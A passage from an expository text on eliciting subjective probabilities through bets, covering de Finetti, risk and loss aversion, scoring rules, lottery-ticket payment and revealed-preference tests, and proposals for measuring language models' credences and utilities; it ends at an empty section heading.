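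Dora would also pay at most $43.75 for a ticket on tails, although the two tickets together pay $100 for certain. No opponent can exploit this, because she refuses to sell at those prices. If she already holds the ticket on heads, she will pay up to $56.25 for the one on tails, since buying it removes her risk. So her price for a ticket depends on what else she holds. De Finetti's theorem assumes that the price of a package is the sum of the prices of the tickets in it. Angelini and Maturo, who compare his assumption with risk aversion, treat this as an exact property on which the definition of probability rests. That is a reasonable way to set up a definition, but Dora's prices don't have this property.

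### De Finetti's later views

De Finetti came to share some of these doubts. In a footnote added in 1964 to his 1937 paper, he conceded that it would have been better to work with expected utilities, as Ramsey had. Gillies reports that de Finetti's 1970 book relies mainly on decision theory, though de Finetti still seemed sceptical about utility. For practical purposes, he relied on the "hypothesis of rigidity", his name for the assumption that people's utility for money is close enough to linear when the payoffs are small.

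In one of his last papers, from 1981, de Finetti wrote that betting "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games". An opponent who chooses the stakes may know something the person naming prices does not, and that person may try to guess what the opponent will do. De Finetti said this was why he had used *proper scoring rules* in his forecasting experiments. Such a rule scores forecasters on the probability they report and what then happens, and an honest report gives them the best expected score.

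In the simplest example, someone who reports a probability of r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event occurs and r² if it doesn't. If their credence is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is smallest when r equals p. No opponent is involved.

But utility still matters if the score is paid in money. Suppose Dora has no other money and will receive $100 minus $100 times the penalty. Her credence in rain is 0.75. If every dollar were worth the same to her, she would report 0.75. With her square-root utility, she does best by reporting about 0.69, because a report nearer 0.5 makes her two possible payments more equal.

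### How small a stake is small enough?

We can estimate how far a price lies from a credence if the utility function is smooth, meaning that it has no sharp corners. For a small change x in someone's wealth,

u(W + x) ≈ u(W) + u′x + ½u″x².

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar, and u″ is the rate at which that value changes as the person gets richer. It is negative for someone who is risk averse. Applying this to both sides of the bet gives the expected gain in utility from buying the ticket:

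(p − q)Su′ + ½S²u″ × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

If the stake is small, p is close to q, so we can replace p by q inside the square brackets, which then simplify to q(1 − q). An indifferent buyer expects no gain, so we set the whole expression to zero and divide by Su′. Writing a for −u″/u′, we get

p − q ≈ ½ × a × S × q × (1 − q).

A buyer's credence exceeds the buying price by about ½*aSp*(1 − *p*), where *S* is the stake, *p* is the price, and *a* is the person's absolute risk aversion. A seller's credence lies below the selling price by about the same amount. Economists usually credit this measure of risk aversion to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, who wrote about it in the 1960s. The finance scholar Mark Rubinstein argued that de Finetti had formulated it in 1952 and applied it to small bets. *De Finetti on Risk Aversion* (Kadane and Bellone 2009) examines how far that is true and corrects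 some minor errors in de Finetti's work.

Suppose Frida has $1,000 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her total, which makes a equal to 1/1,000. She is just willing to buy a ticket on rain at a price of 0.5. What her credence must be depends on the stake:

| Stake | Credence from the approximation | Exact credence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.50125 | 0.50125 |
| $100 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| $1,000 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
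| $2,000 | 0.75 | 1 |

With the $1,000 ticket she could win or lose $500, so the exact figure is ln 2 / (ln 1.5 + ln 2), or about 0.631. With the $2,000 ticket she could lose everything, and logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so she would have to be certain of rain. But with a $10 ticket, an observer would be wrong by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Averaging a person's buying and selling prices reduces the error further, because the two errors have opposite signs and roughly cancel. In Dora's case the average of $43.75 and $56.25 is $50, which gives her credence of 0.5 exactly, even though the stake is as large as her wealth.

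### Losses that count double

The approximation doesn't work for someone whose utility has a sharp corner at their present wealth. Suppose someone feels every dollar lost twice as strongly as a dollar gained. They will buy a ticket at a price of q per dollar of stake when p(1 − q) is at least 2(1 − p)q. The stake cancels from both sides, so the condition is the same for $1,000 as for one cent. At a price of 0.5 it becomes p ≥ 2(1 − p), so someone who is indifferent has a credence of 2/3.

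A seller at the same price needs a credence of 1/3 or less, so anyone with a credence between 1/3 and 2/3 will refuse both sides of the bet, however small it is. Here too, averaging the buying and selling prices gives a figure closer to the credence, but not an exact match. Someone with a credence of 0.8 would buy at 0.667 and sell at 0.889, which average 0.778.

Psychologists and economists call this kind of preference *loss aversion*. It is unlikely to be just a stronger form of ordinary risk aversion that fades when the stakes are small enough. The economist Matthew Rabin showed why in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). He proved that if people maximize the expected utility of their total wealth, even slight risk aversion over modest sums implies an absurd amount over large ones.

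The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich they are. Winning $110 must then add no more utility for them than losing $100 takes away. Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the last dollar they could win is worth at most 100/110 of the last dollar they could lose. These two dollars are $210 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh whenever this person becomes $210 richer.

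Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to them at their present wealth. The next $210 are then worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. These limits shrink so fast that no prize, however large, can be worth more than 2,310 units. Each dollar also becomes at least a tenth more valuable with every $210 they lose, so losing $1,680 takes away more than 2,400 units. They would therefore have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars.

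Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one. If people maximized the expected utility of their wealth, their utility would be almost a straight line over the sums in a typical experiment, which would help de Finetti. But they would then accept the small bet, so something else must explain why they refuse it. Rabin suspected loss aversion, which doesn't fade as stakes shrink. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to a broad range of rival theories, so giving up expected utility is not enough to escape the problem.

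The Stanford students' results also count against the hypothesis of rigidity, because their utilities were far from proportional to money even at stakes of a few cents.

### Trifles

Ramsey had raised a different objection to small stakes, which was that they spoil the measurement by introducing "the new factor of reluctance to bother about trifles". For example, under the scoring rule, a report that misses the credence by 0.05 raises the expected penalty by 0.05², or 0.0025. If a penalty of 1 costs a dollar, the mistake costs a quarter of a cent on average, and few people would think hard to avoid that. If a penalty of 1 cost $1,000, the mistake would cost $2.50, but then the curvature of utility would matter again.

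Gillies thinks experimenters can find a stake large enough to make people think but too small to hurt them financially, especially if they want the experiment to succeed. This seems right for someone like Frida, who has $1,000 and a smooth utility function, but no stake would be small enough to remove the effect of loss aversion. Gillies prefers money bets partly because he regards a satisfactory measure of utility as virtually impossible. He finds no way, for example, to compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading. But to correct bets for money, an observer needs only the utility of sums of money, which the Stanford experimenters measured.

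### Money that already depends on the event

So far we have assumed that, apart from the bet itself, the person's wealth is the same whether or not the event occurs. Kadane and Winkler (1987) point out in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that this is often false, and that small stakes don't correct for it.

Suppose Frida grows fruit. She will have $500 if there is a frost and $1,500 if there isn't, and her credence in a frost is 0.25. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/500 to her after a frost and 1/1,500 otherwise. The price at which she is indifferent to a tiny ticket on frost satisfies

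0.25 × (1 − q) / 500 = 0.75 × q / 1,500

so q is 0.5, twice her credence. She overpays because the ticket works as insurance. Making it smaller still leaves the price at 0.5. Her case resembles that of Emil, the ice cream seller whose choices fitted several credences in rain, but her utility function for total wealth never changes. Only her wealth does.

Kadane and Winkler therefore add a condition to de Finetti's hypothesis. The payoffs must still be small, but the rest of the person's fortune must also be independent of the event. This is easy to satisfy for a football match in which the person has no financial interest. It is harder for the experts whose opinions people most want to measure. A fruit farmer knows a lot about frost but may also lose income because of it, and an oil company's geologist may own shares in the company.

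The problem is worse when people can already bet on the event in a market. Suppose anyone can buy or sell, for 50 cents, tickets that pay $1 if there is a frost, and consider two people with $1,000 each and logarithmic utility. One has a credence of 0.25 in frost and does best by selling 1,000 tickets, which leaves them with $500 after a frost and $1,500 otherwise. The other has a credence of 0.6 and does best by buying 400, which leaves them with $1,200 after a frost and $800 otherwise. Both will now price one more ticket at 50 cents, because if they valued it at more or less than that, they would already have bought or sold more. An experimenter who asks for their prices will therefore learn the market price but nothing about their credences.

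### Paying in chances of a prize

The British statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961 that bets should pay in lottery tickets instead of money. Suppose 100 tickets are in a draw for a single prize of $100, so that each ticket adds one percentage point to its owner's chance of winning. Someone who holds k tickets has an expected utility of

u(no prize) + (k/100) × [u(prize) − u(no prize)].

This is a straight line in k, whatever the shape of the person's utility for money. Curvature in utility can only show up with at least three outcomes, and here there are only two, winning the $100 and not winning it.

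Suppose Dora holds 50 tickets, and her credence in rain is 0.75. She can give up 15 of them for a contract that pays 20 tickets if it rains. She would then have 55 tickets if it rains and 35 if it doesn't. Her overall chance of the prize would be 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 35% = 50%, the same as if she declined, so she is indifferent. The ratio of tickets given up to tickets paid out is 15/20, or 0.75, which gives us her credence without using her square roots.

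Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann built a theory of subjective probability on the same idea in 1963. Their options combine a "horse lottery", which has unknown chances, with a "roulette lottery", which has known ones. The winning horse determines the bettor's chances in the roulette lottery. Their proof is much shorter than Savage's because they take the roulette chances as given. Like Savage, they have to assume that a prize is worth the same whichever horse wins.

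### Matching a bet to a stated chance

Experimenters can also let people choose between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize with a stated chance, and look for the chance c at which they are indifferent. Both options have the same two outcomes, so the utilities cancel as they did in Savage's comparisons, and c equals the person's credence in the event. Unlike Savage, who inferred the probabilities of his coin sequences from the person's own choices, the experimenter announces the chances.

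This would have put Clara and Ben in the right order, whereas their bets on the home team made Clara look less confident than Ben. Suppose each chooses between winning $100 if the home team wins and winning $100 with a stated chance c. Winning would add 2 units to Clara's utility, so she compares 0.7 × 2 with c × 2 and is indifferent when c is 0.7. It would add 8 units to Ben's, and he is indifferent when c is 0.3. Loss aversion doesn't interfere either, because neither can lose anything.

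To find c, an experimenter can use a procedure that economists call the BDM mechanism, after Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, notes that experimenters often find it confusing to explain, and suggests presenting it as a list of choices between two options. For a credence in rain, the list could have 100 rows:

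- In row 1, choose between $100 if it rains and a 1% chance of $100.
- In row 2, choose between $100 if it rains and a 2% chance of $100.
- The rows continue in this way up to a 100% chance of $100.

The experimenter draws one row at random and carries out the choice made in it. Someone with a credence of 0.7 should take the bet on rain up to about row 70 and the stated chance after that. If they switch after row 60, they accept chances of 61% to 69% when they could have had 70%. But averaged over all 100 rows, this lowers their chance of the prize by only 0.45 percentage points. So a small prize still gives them little reason to choose carefully. The remedy is a bigger prize, which here doesn't bring in the curvature of utility.

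### What the chooser must still do

Both methods require the person to believe the stated chances and to think the draw is independent of the event. Several of the Stanford students seemed not to accept the stated chance for their four-sided die. If someone treats an announced 25% as 20%, the probability we read from a match is wrong by five percentage points.

Payment in tickets also works only if people combine chances as Dora did, treating a 75% chance of 55 tickets and a 25% chance of 35 tickets as equivalent to 50 tickets for certain. Someone who pays more to raise their chance of a prize from 95% to 100% than from 50% to 55% doesn't do this. Neither does someone who thinks of tickets as possessions and feels losing one twice as strongly as gaining one. For that person, a price of 0.5 again means a credence of 2/3.

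Matching is less demanding, because each option is a single chance of a single prize. A person may exaggerate small chances, but if they do so equally for rain and for the draw, the matching chance will still equal their credence. This fails if they prefer known chances to unknown ones. With Ellsberg's urn, someone who judges every bet by its worst possible chance will match a bet on black with a stated chance of 0 and a bet on "red or yellow" with a stated chance of 1/3, although the two should add up to 1.

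Frida's fruit still causes trouble as well. If she wins $100, her utility rises by ln(600/500), or 0.182, after a frost and by ln(1,600/1,500), or 0.065, otherwise. She therefore matches a bet on frost with a stated chance of about 0.485, although her credence is 0.25. Kadane and Winkler analysed such cases in 1988, in a paper that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted. It compares payment in lottery chances with scoring rules and with promissory notes, which are tickets of de Finetti's kind:

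| The person's situation | Lottery chances | Scoring rules and promissory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth the same | Gives the credence | Give the credence |
| Curved utility, but no other stake in the event | Gives the credence | Approach the credence as the payoffs shrink to zero |
| Curved utility and another stake in the event | Can give a different number | Can give a different number |

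### Laboratory tests of lottery tickets

Anyone who maximizes expected utility should be *risk neutral* in lottery tickets, meaning that they care only about the average number they receive. Economists began to pay people in tickets for this reason, often in experiments about something other than belief. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, tested whether this works. They asked people to choose between lotteries and to put values on them, and paid one group in money and another in tickets. The group paid in tickets departed significantly further from risk neutrality than the group paid in money. The difference grew when participants could easily look up the average payoff of each option, so difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to explain it.

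A later paper, *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, reports the opposite result from an experiment that reduced the procedure to its bare essentials. Participants were generally risk averse about money, but paying them in lottery tickets moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. The result also held when people made several choices and were paid for one of them.

Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, ran two standard tests of risk aversion with prizes paid in lottery tickets, and compared the answers with those that people from the same pool had given for money in earlier studies. Tickets did not significantly change the proportion of risk-neutral choices. This comparison is weaker than one from a single study that assigned people to money or tickets at random. Still, two of these three experiments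 found no benefit, and none shows that tickets make most people risk neutral.

These experiments used known chances, so they tested how people respond to tickets, not whether the method recovers their credences. But someone who isn't risk neutral in tickets when the chances are known probably won't be when betting on rain, and if they aren't, the price they name will differ from their credence.

Experimenters can instead pay in money and correct the answers afterwards. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a gap between theorists, who stress that recovering a hidden probability takes either strong assumptions or adjustments to what people report, and much of the experimental work. When the adjustment is small, we can use the small-stakes formula. Suppose Frida's choices between lotteries with known chances show that her absolute risk aversion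 is 1/1,000, and she will pay at most $50 for a $100 ticket on a football match. We add 0.0125 to her price of 0.5 per dollar of prize, which gives a credence of 0.5125. This method measures her utility before her credence, as Ramsey did, but uses stated chances in place of his neutral proposition.

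## Which of these assumptions can choices test at all?

Frida's observer corrected her price by assuming that she values money in the same way whether she is choosing between lotteries or betting on football. More of her choices could show that this assumption is wrong. But no bet on the weather could show that Emil, the ice cream seller, values a dollar more when it rains. Other assumptions cannot be tested because they require infinitely many options.

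| | Ramsey | Savage | De Finetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few choices can refute it | Preferences are transitive. A credence comes out the same for all prizes. | Preferences are transitive. States in which two acts agree don't matter. The size of a prize doesn't affect which event a person bets on. | A person has one price for buying and selling a ticket. The price of a package is the sum of the prices of its tickets. |
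| No finite set of choices can refute it | Some neutral proposition has a credence of one half. Between any two outcomes there is another exactly halfway in utility. | Some division of the states makes every part as improbable as we like. | For any number n, some n equally probable events cover all the states. |
| No choices between ordinary bets can settle it | The gap in value between two prizes is the same whether or not the neutral proposition is true. | A prize is worth the same in every state. | The rest of the person's wealth doesn't depend on the event. |

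Three choices are enough to show that someone's preferences run in a circle, and two choices about Ellsberg's urn are enough to show that they violate the sure-thing principle. Dora's lowest selling price was above her highest buying price, which refutes the assumption of a single price. If a chooser's answers vary, the observer has to repeat each question to rule out a mistake, but the number of questions is still finite.

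The assumptions in the middle row are structural, and an observer can't refute them by failing to find what they require. Suppose someone turns down $100 because accepting it would mean being killed if a coin lands heads 20 times in a row. They also refuse when the condition is 30 heads in a row, or 40. Savage's sixth postulate requires only that some number of heads makes the risk negligible, so these refusals don't contradict it, even if the person really thinks death is infinitely bad. More generally, if some credences and utilities fit a finite record of choices, they will still fit if we add a coin the person has never bet on and suppose they consider all its sequences of heads and tails equally probable.

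An observer can't tell from choices when the assumptions in the bottom row fail. If a win enlarges the gap between every pair of prizes in the same proportion, a football fan who is indifferent to swapping one pair of prizes will be indifferent to swapping any other pair, so trying other prizes won't reveal that the result matters. The observer would notice only if a win enlarged some gaps by a greater proportion than others.

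### Testing a finite set of purchases

The economists Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a way to test expected utility with a finite number of choices. They consider a person who spends a budget on tickets that each pay out in one state. Suppose Greta can buy tickets that pay $10 if it rains on Saturday, and others that pay $10 if it stays dry. She has $16 to spend on Monday and $35 on Tuesday. These purchases, rescaled from an example in their *Supplement to "Savage in the Market"* (2015), fail the test:

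| Day | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6 | $4 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | $5 | $5 | 3 | 4 |

On Monday Greta buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets, although rain tickets cost 1.5 times as much. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) points out that a person may buy more in the more expensive state because they think it more likely, so this choice is not a mistake in itself. She will have $20 if it rains and $10 if it doesn't. If each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, an extra dollar in the rain is worth no more than one in dry weather. Since she pays 1.5 times as much for it, she must think rain at least 1.5 times as probable as dry weather, which means a credence of at least 0.6. On Tuesday the prices are equal and she chooses to have more money in dry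 weather, so her credence in rain must be at most 0.5, which is incompatible with Monday's minimum of 0.6.

The same reasoning works as an equation. If Greta spends her budget as well as she can, the last dollar she spends on each kind of ticket must add the same expected utility. For each state and each day,

credence in the state × u′(payoff in the state) = λ × price of the ticket.

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar at a given payoff, and λ depends on how much an extra dollar of budget is worth to her that day. Nobody can observe the credence, u′ or λ. But there are four such equations, and we can divide them so that the credences and the λs cancel:

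[u′(20) / u′(10)] × [u′(40) / u′(30)] = (6/4) × (5/5) = 1.5.

Each fraction on the left compares a larger payoff with a smaller one, so neither can be above 1 if extra dollars never become more valuable. Their product can't be 1.5, so no utility function of this kind fits.

Echenique and Saito's general condition extends this to any number of states and purchases. The observer lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger first in each pair. Every state must come first as often as second, and so must every occasion, so that the credences and the λs cancel. The observer then multiplies the prices of the larger payoffs and divides by the prices of the smaller ones. If the result is above 1 for any such list, the purchases fail the condition.

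Echenique and Saito proved that purchases pass the test if and only if some set of credences and some concave utility function fit all of them. A utility function is *concave* if each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so an observer can solve the problem efficiently by computer instead of checking every list by hand.

### What it means to fail or pass

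Greta may have failed because money is worth different amounts to her in different weather. Her purchases fit if an extra dollar in the rain has a weight of 3 when she has $20 and 1 when she has $30, while an extra dollar in dry weather has a weight of 2 when she has $10 and 1 when she has $40. But each weight is a credence multiplied by a utility, and her purchases don't determine how to divide it between the two. A looser version of the test allows the value of money to depend on the weather by comparing payoffs only within the same state. A person fails it if, for instance, they buy more rain tickets and fewer dry ones when rain tickets become more expensive relative to dry ones.

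A new forecast on Monday evening could also explain Greta's purchases. The test assumes that her credence stays the same, and if it could change with every purchase, any purchases would pass. She may also enjoy risk over some range of payoffs. In one of Echenique and Saito's examples, a person values the tenth dollar twice as much as any other and fails the test, although they maximize expected utility with a credence of 1/3 in one of the states. In another, a person treats two states as equally probable and dislikes risk, but fails because they don't maximize expected utility. So a person who fails the test may still have a definite credence.

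Passing the test doesn't identify a credence either. Suppose Greta had bought 5 rain tickets and 2 dry ones on Tuesday, so that she would have $50 in the rain and $20 otherwise. Her purchases would then fit any credence in rain from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1. For example:

| Credence in rain | Value of an extra dollar when she has $10 | When she has $20 | When she has $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
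| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 9 | 1 |

More purchases at other prices would narrow this range. Without the endless supply of options that the structural assumptions provide, however, an observer usually gets a range of credences instead of a single number. These assumptions don't make expected utility any easier to refute.

Emil would pass the test however many tickets he bought, because his choices also fit a credence of 2/3 in rain and a dollar that is worth the same in any weather. The test can detect a difference between states only if it changes the shape of his utility function and the prices vary enough. With two states and two purchases, if a person has more money in the rain both times, the test can't distinguish a utility that depends on the weather from one that doesn't. It also can't distinguish someone with a single credence from Gilboa and Schmeidler's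 cautious chooser, who has a range of them. Echenique and Saito needed four purchases to construct a case in which the test can distinguish those two choosers.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran tests of this kind on people. Most participants' purchases fitted some utility function over combinations of tickets, but not one that splits into credences and a utility for money. People bought less of a ticket when its price rose, as expected utility theory predicts, but their response was too weak to fit it. Allowing for a range of credences didn't explain their purchases any better.

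### A proposal for language models

Andrews proposes giving language models tasks like Greta's. The researcher assigns the model a role, describes the possible states and asks it to divide a budget between tickets, then repeats this at many different prices. Nobody has to know how likely the states are, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another. The role should stay the same throughout, since a model has no reason to make the same choices as a cautious pensioner and as a gambler. The wording should vary, and if a model buys different tickets when the researcher rephrases the same problem, Andrews counts any resulting inconsistency against it.

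Few choosers would pass perfectly, so Andrews also measures how badly they fail. To ignore differences between nearly equal payoffs, we count one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after we multiply it by some number e below 1. Greta's original purchases pass once $40 no longer counts as larger than $30, which happens when e is 0.75, so her penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If she had divided Tuesday's budget almost evenly, buying 3.45 rain tickets and 3.55 dry ones, she would still have failed, but with a penalty of only about 0.03.

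*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) instead measures how much we must adjust the prices, the credences or the utilities to make the purchases fit. By this measure Greta is off by a factor of 1.5 in both cases, because only the order of her payoffs matters. Andrews's measure seems better suited to a chooser whose answers vary a little between runs, because small variations around an even split barely affect it.

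Andrews also suggests training models to reduce the penalty. If the penalty fell to zero, some credences and some utility function would fit everything the model bought in the test. They could still be terrible, since a model that is 99% sure of rain in the Sahara can pass as easily as a good forecaster.

As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of whether one set of credences and one utility function together fit a language model's choices. Researchers had tested parts of the theory, for example by checking whether a model's purchases fit some utility function.

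### Does fitting a credence mean having one?

Suppose a chooser passes every test and answers so many questions that only one set of credences fits. Philosophers disagree about whether the chooser then has those credences.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that unless we assume that people maximize expected utility, the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose one person has degrees of belief of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, and weighs utilities by these numbers. Another person's degrees of belief are the squares of those numbers, 0.5625 and 0.0625, but this person weighs utilities by the square roots of their degrees of belief. The two will make the same choices, although the second person's degrees of belief add up to 0.625. We could reply that the squares express the same beliefs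 on another scale, as Fahrenheit does for temperature. But then whether someone's degrees of belief add up to 1 depends partly on which scale we choose.

Eriksson and Hájek concluded from their Zen monk example that no account can define credences in terms of preferences. The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2011 that real people don't choose as the representation theorems require. If so, the theorems can't explain what real people's credences are.

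Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, agrees that a person's preferences don't always determine their credences, but doubts that Ramsey or Savage thought they did. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", so he took beliefs to be among the causes of preferences. He also offered his method only for people who satisfy his axioms.

Elliott also shows that the objection holds without the monk, because some people who do care about things also have preferences that fit several sets of credences, as Dora's ranking of news about the weather did. Theorists can exclude these cases only with strong extra axioms, such as Savage's sixth postulate, and critics find these axioms the least plausible. The philosopher James Joyce called the way theorists obtain unique credences "mostly smoke and mirrors".

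*Interpretationists* answer that a person has whatever credences and utilities make the best sense of that person. Patrick Maher takes this to mean making better sense of the person's preferences than any rival interpretation does. David Lewis also wanted the interpretation to give the person beliefs that are reasonable in light of their evidence, and desires that suit the life they have led. If Emil has just read a forecast that gives rain a 50% chance, and he earns nothing on rainy days, it makes more sense to think that his credence in rain is 0.5 and he needs money more when it rains than to think that his credence is 2/3. But the observer now relies on Emil's evidence and circumstances as well as his choices.

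Elliott thinks even this is not enough. Imagine two monks, Zee and Zed, who have lived the same life and seen the same evidence, but whose credences in rain are 0.7 and 0.6. Both are indifferent between all outcomes, and will remain so whatever they learn about the weather. An interpreter can't tell from their preferences and evidence which monk has which credence.

Elliott tells Zee and Zed apart by what they would choose if they came to want things. Suppose both came to assign a utility of 1 to $100, 0.7 to a cup of tea and 0 to getting nothing. Zee would then be indifferent between the tea and a bet that pays $100 if it rains. Zed would prefer the tea, because the bet would be worth only 0.6 to Zed.

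To show how an observer could use this idea, Elliott imagines a robot with a transparent head that contains one compartment for beliefs and one for desires. Different settings of the two compartments can produce the same behaviour, so watching the robot choose isn't enough to identify its beliefs. But the observer can also work out how the robot would choose with the same beliefs and every other possible setting of its desires. Elliott argues that only one set of credences would fit all of these choices.

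This answers Eriksson and Hájek, since it ties credences to preferences and still allows for the monk. Using it to measure anyone's credences is harder. Elliott grants that humans won't follow a decision theory as exactly as the robot does. The method also needs some limit on what the chooser could come to want. If Emil could come to value money any number of times more in the rain, the full range of ways he might bet on the weather would be the same for every credence between 0 and 1. The method therefore still needs the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, or another assumption that serves the same purpose.

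### What it means to call a language model confident

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a language model is 75% confident of something, they mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible but not established that models have credences, and that the usual ways of measuring credences may not work even if models have them. Their paper dates from 2024, but much of it concerns what would count as evidence rather than what any particular model can do.

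Keeling and Street think researchers want numbers that reflect what a model believes, not just numbers that match how often it is right. Many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and recognize that a model could produce accurate numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street also doubt that researchers mean credences in Savage's sense, which summarize a pattern of choices, because the evidence would then have to be consistent choices. Researchers instead ask the model how confident it is, count how often it repeats an answer, or look up the probability it gives to a word such as "True".

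Keeling and Street argue that the best argument that models have credences would be that credences explain what models can do. Researchers have trained separate programs to tell true statements from false ones using only the activity inside a language model, and these programs do better than chance. This suggests that the activity carries information about truth. But the same result could occur if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. So an observer who looks inside a model still has to separate belief from desire.

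Counting a language model's answers is a difficult way to measure its credence, because the frequencies depend on settings the user can change. One of these is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the program favours the most probable words. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 90% of the time at 0.5 and about 63% of the time at 2. The model's credence should not depend on the user's settings. Keeling and Street consider using the temperature from the model's training, which is typically 1, but other settings also affect the frequencies, such as a rule that excludes all but the few most probable words.

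Sampling temperature affects measurements of indifference less than measurements of confidence. If "accept" and "decline" are equally probable at one temperature, they are equally probable at every temperature. So when a model answers in a single word, an observer can avoid this distortion by looking for the bet the model accepts half the time, as Mosteller and Nogee did with people. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature also affects the reasoning, and the bet it accepts half the time may change.

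## Can a neutral event be found for a language model?

Ramsey's method begins with indifference between a bet and the same bet with its prizes swapped. Researchers can offer this choice to a language model as easily as to a person, and they can repeat it thousands of times. No one seems to have published such an experiment, though a few studies have come close. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had the model Gemma choose 3,000 times between gambles on $0, $50 and $100, but they told it all the probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* leaves the model's utilities unspecified, as Ramsey did, but starts from the probabilities that models report. Andrews proposes tests based on the work of de Finetti and of Echenique and Saito, but not on Ramsey's.

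### Ramsey's first step as a protocol

Suppose the event is that a die with ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three lands on ZOJ. The prizes are $100 and nothing. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Check that the model clearly prefers $100 to nothing.
2. Check that it values each prize equally with and without the event. For example, ask whether it would prefer "you receive $100 and the die shows ZOJ" or "you receive $100 and the die shows ZEJ".
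3. Offer the prize swap: "$100 if ZOJ, nothing if ZEJ" against "nothing if ZOJ, $100 if ZEJ".
4. Repeat the swap with other pairs of prizes.

Each question should go into a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers might repeat them or alternate between the options. Zhu and colleagues therefore left all earlier choices out of the prompt and randomized the order of the gambles.

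The second step goes beyond ordinary bets, which could never reveal that a football fan values every prize more after a win. The model only compares two descriptions, so nobody has to make the die land on ZOJ. *Utility Engineering* asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and that question already has the right form. A researcher who asks it relies on answers about imagined outcomes, as Bradley did with people.

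### Why a tie is weak evidence

A model that answers at random will choose each side of the swap half the time, whatever its credence. To see how much a tie can tell us, we need a rule that connects utilities to the frequency of choices. Under the *logit* rule,

ln(share choosing X / share choosing Y) = s × (U(X) − U(Y)).

The left side is called the *log-odds*. U is the expected utility of an option, and s measures how sharply the chooser responds to differences in utility. Let k be the log-odds of choosing the better prize, A, over the worse one, B, when both are on offer for certain. Then k = s × (u(A) − u(B)). If p is the credence in the event, the two bets in the swap differ in expected utility by (2p − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)), so the log-odds of choosing the bet that pays A if the event occurs are

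k × (2p − 1).

This is zero if p is one half, but also if k is zero. When k is small, the log-odds are close to zero for every credence. Suppose a researcher finds that the model's share in the swap is somewhere between 45% and 55%. The credences that fit depend on how strongly the model prefers the better prize:

| How often the model picks the better prize outright | k | Credences that fit |
|---|---|---|
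| 50% | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

So the first step of the protocol has to establish a strong preference. Ramsey needed only a strict one because he assumed that the chooser never makes mistakes.

The researcher also needs almost 400 answers to estimate a share near one half to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If a model splits 20 answers evenly, its true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and its credence anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63 even with the strongest preference in the table. Researchers can avoid this sampling error if they can see the model's probability for each possible answer. Ansari (2026) did this for random numbers in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computing the probability of each number instead of counting sampled answers.

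A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities so that the log-odds of two tokens equal the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, this is exactly the logit rule that economists use, with the scores in place of utilities. This is a good reason to use the rule for language models, but nothing in the program ensures that the score for a bet is an expected utility. If, for example, scores responded only half as strongly to bets as to certain prizes, the range of credences in the bottom row would be twice as wide, from 0.45 to 0.55.

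A researcher can use a second event to test whether the model's choices respond to probabilities at all, such as by offering the same prizes on whether an ordinary die shows a six. A model with a credence of 1/6 and a k of 3.89 should choose the bet that pays $100 on a six only about 7% of the time. If it chooses that bet half the time, we can't infer its credence in ZOJ from its tie there. This test uses a stated chance, but only to check whether the model's choices respond to it.

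### Making one bet slightly better

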